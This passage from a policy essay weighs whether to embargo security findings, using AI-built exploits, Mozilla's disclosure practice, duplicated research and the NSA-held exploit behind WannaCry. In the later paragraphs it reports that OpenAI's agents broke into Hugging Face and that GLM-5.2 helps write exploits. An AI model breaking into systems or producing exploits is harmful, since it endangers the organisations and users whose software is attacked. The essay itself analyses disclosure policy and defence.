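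The delay shortens this exposure only if defenders use it to prepare. If the holder tells nobody, defenders start work when attackers do, and the exposure lasts the full 36 months whether the embargo was two months or two years. The embargo then postpones the harm without reducing it, so sharing the result with defenders early can do more good than a longer embargo.

Even quick defences can now be too slow. Xiao and colleagues note that Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, but GLM 5.3 took at most two days to build an attack from a published fix. Epoch spent about $100,000 trying to do the same with Chrome and failed, although a better model might succeed. Epoch advises developers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

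Other defenders can speed up much less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic of open release who observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. To protect users who update slowly, Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company made an exception for some of the flaws Mythos Preview found because the rest of the software industry urgently needed to learn from them.

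### What waiting costs

Secrecy lets mistakes go uncorrected. Herr and colleagues' study of rediscovery had gone through peer review and further revisions, yet two errors came to light after publication. Lawfare's *What You See Is What You Get* acknowledges that one concerned how they had relied on records of duplicate reports for Chrome. Linked entries in a bug tracker don't always mean that two people found the same flaw. The first version estimated that people rediscover 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year, but the corrected figure for the whole dataset was 12.7 per cent. If a government had kept the study secret, its officials might still be using the higher numbers.

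Rivals also repeat work that somebody has already finished. In the model, one rival that needs 24 months on average spends about 9.4 months repeating finished work during a 12-month embargo. With twelve such rivals, the embargo lasts only two months on average, but all twelve are working during that time, so together they spend about 24 months. More rivals therefore shorten the delay but increase the total duplication. Not all of the duplicated work is wasted, since Schrottenloher improved slightly on Google's circuits while reconstructing them.

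Authors who wait can lose credit. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races to work out the structures of proteins and found that teams that came second received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners, a smaller penalty than many scientists fear. The penalty could be larger for someone who keeps a result secret for years, since the losing teams in these races usually still published. A hash commitment can prove who was first, but other scientists cannot cite or build on a paper they cannot read.

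Defenders lose time when they cannot get the tools or details they need. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Because the model is open, Hugging Face could run it without asking a rival developer for access. But GLM-5.2's safeguards do not stop it from helping to write exploits, so its open availability also created a risk for everyone else.

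Secrecy also gives power to people whom outsiders cannot hold to account. The American government decides privately which software flaws to report to vendors and which to keep for spying. RAND's low rate of rediscovery supports keeping more, and the higher rates for Chrome and Android support reporting more, but only officials know which kind of flaw they hold. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published an exploit that the NSA had kept, and the WannaCry attack used it a month later. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but many British hospitals had not installed it and had to cancel appointments. An agency could make its decisions easier to judge by publishing each year how many flaws it holds, how long it has held them and how many have since been found by others, without naming any of the flaws.
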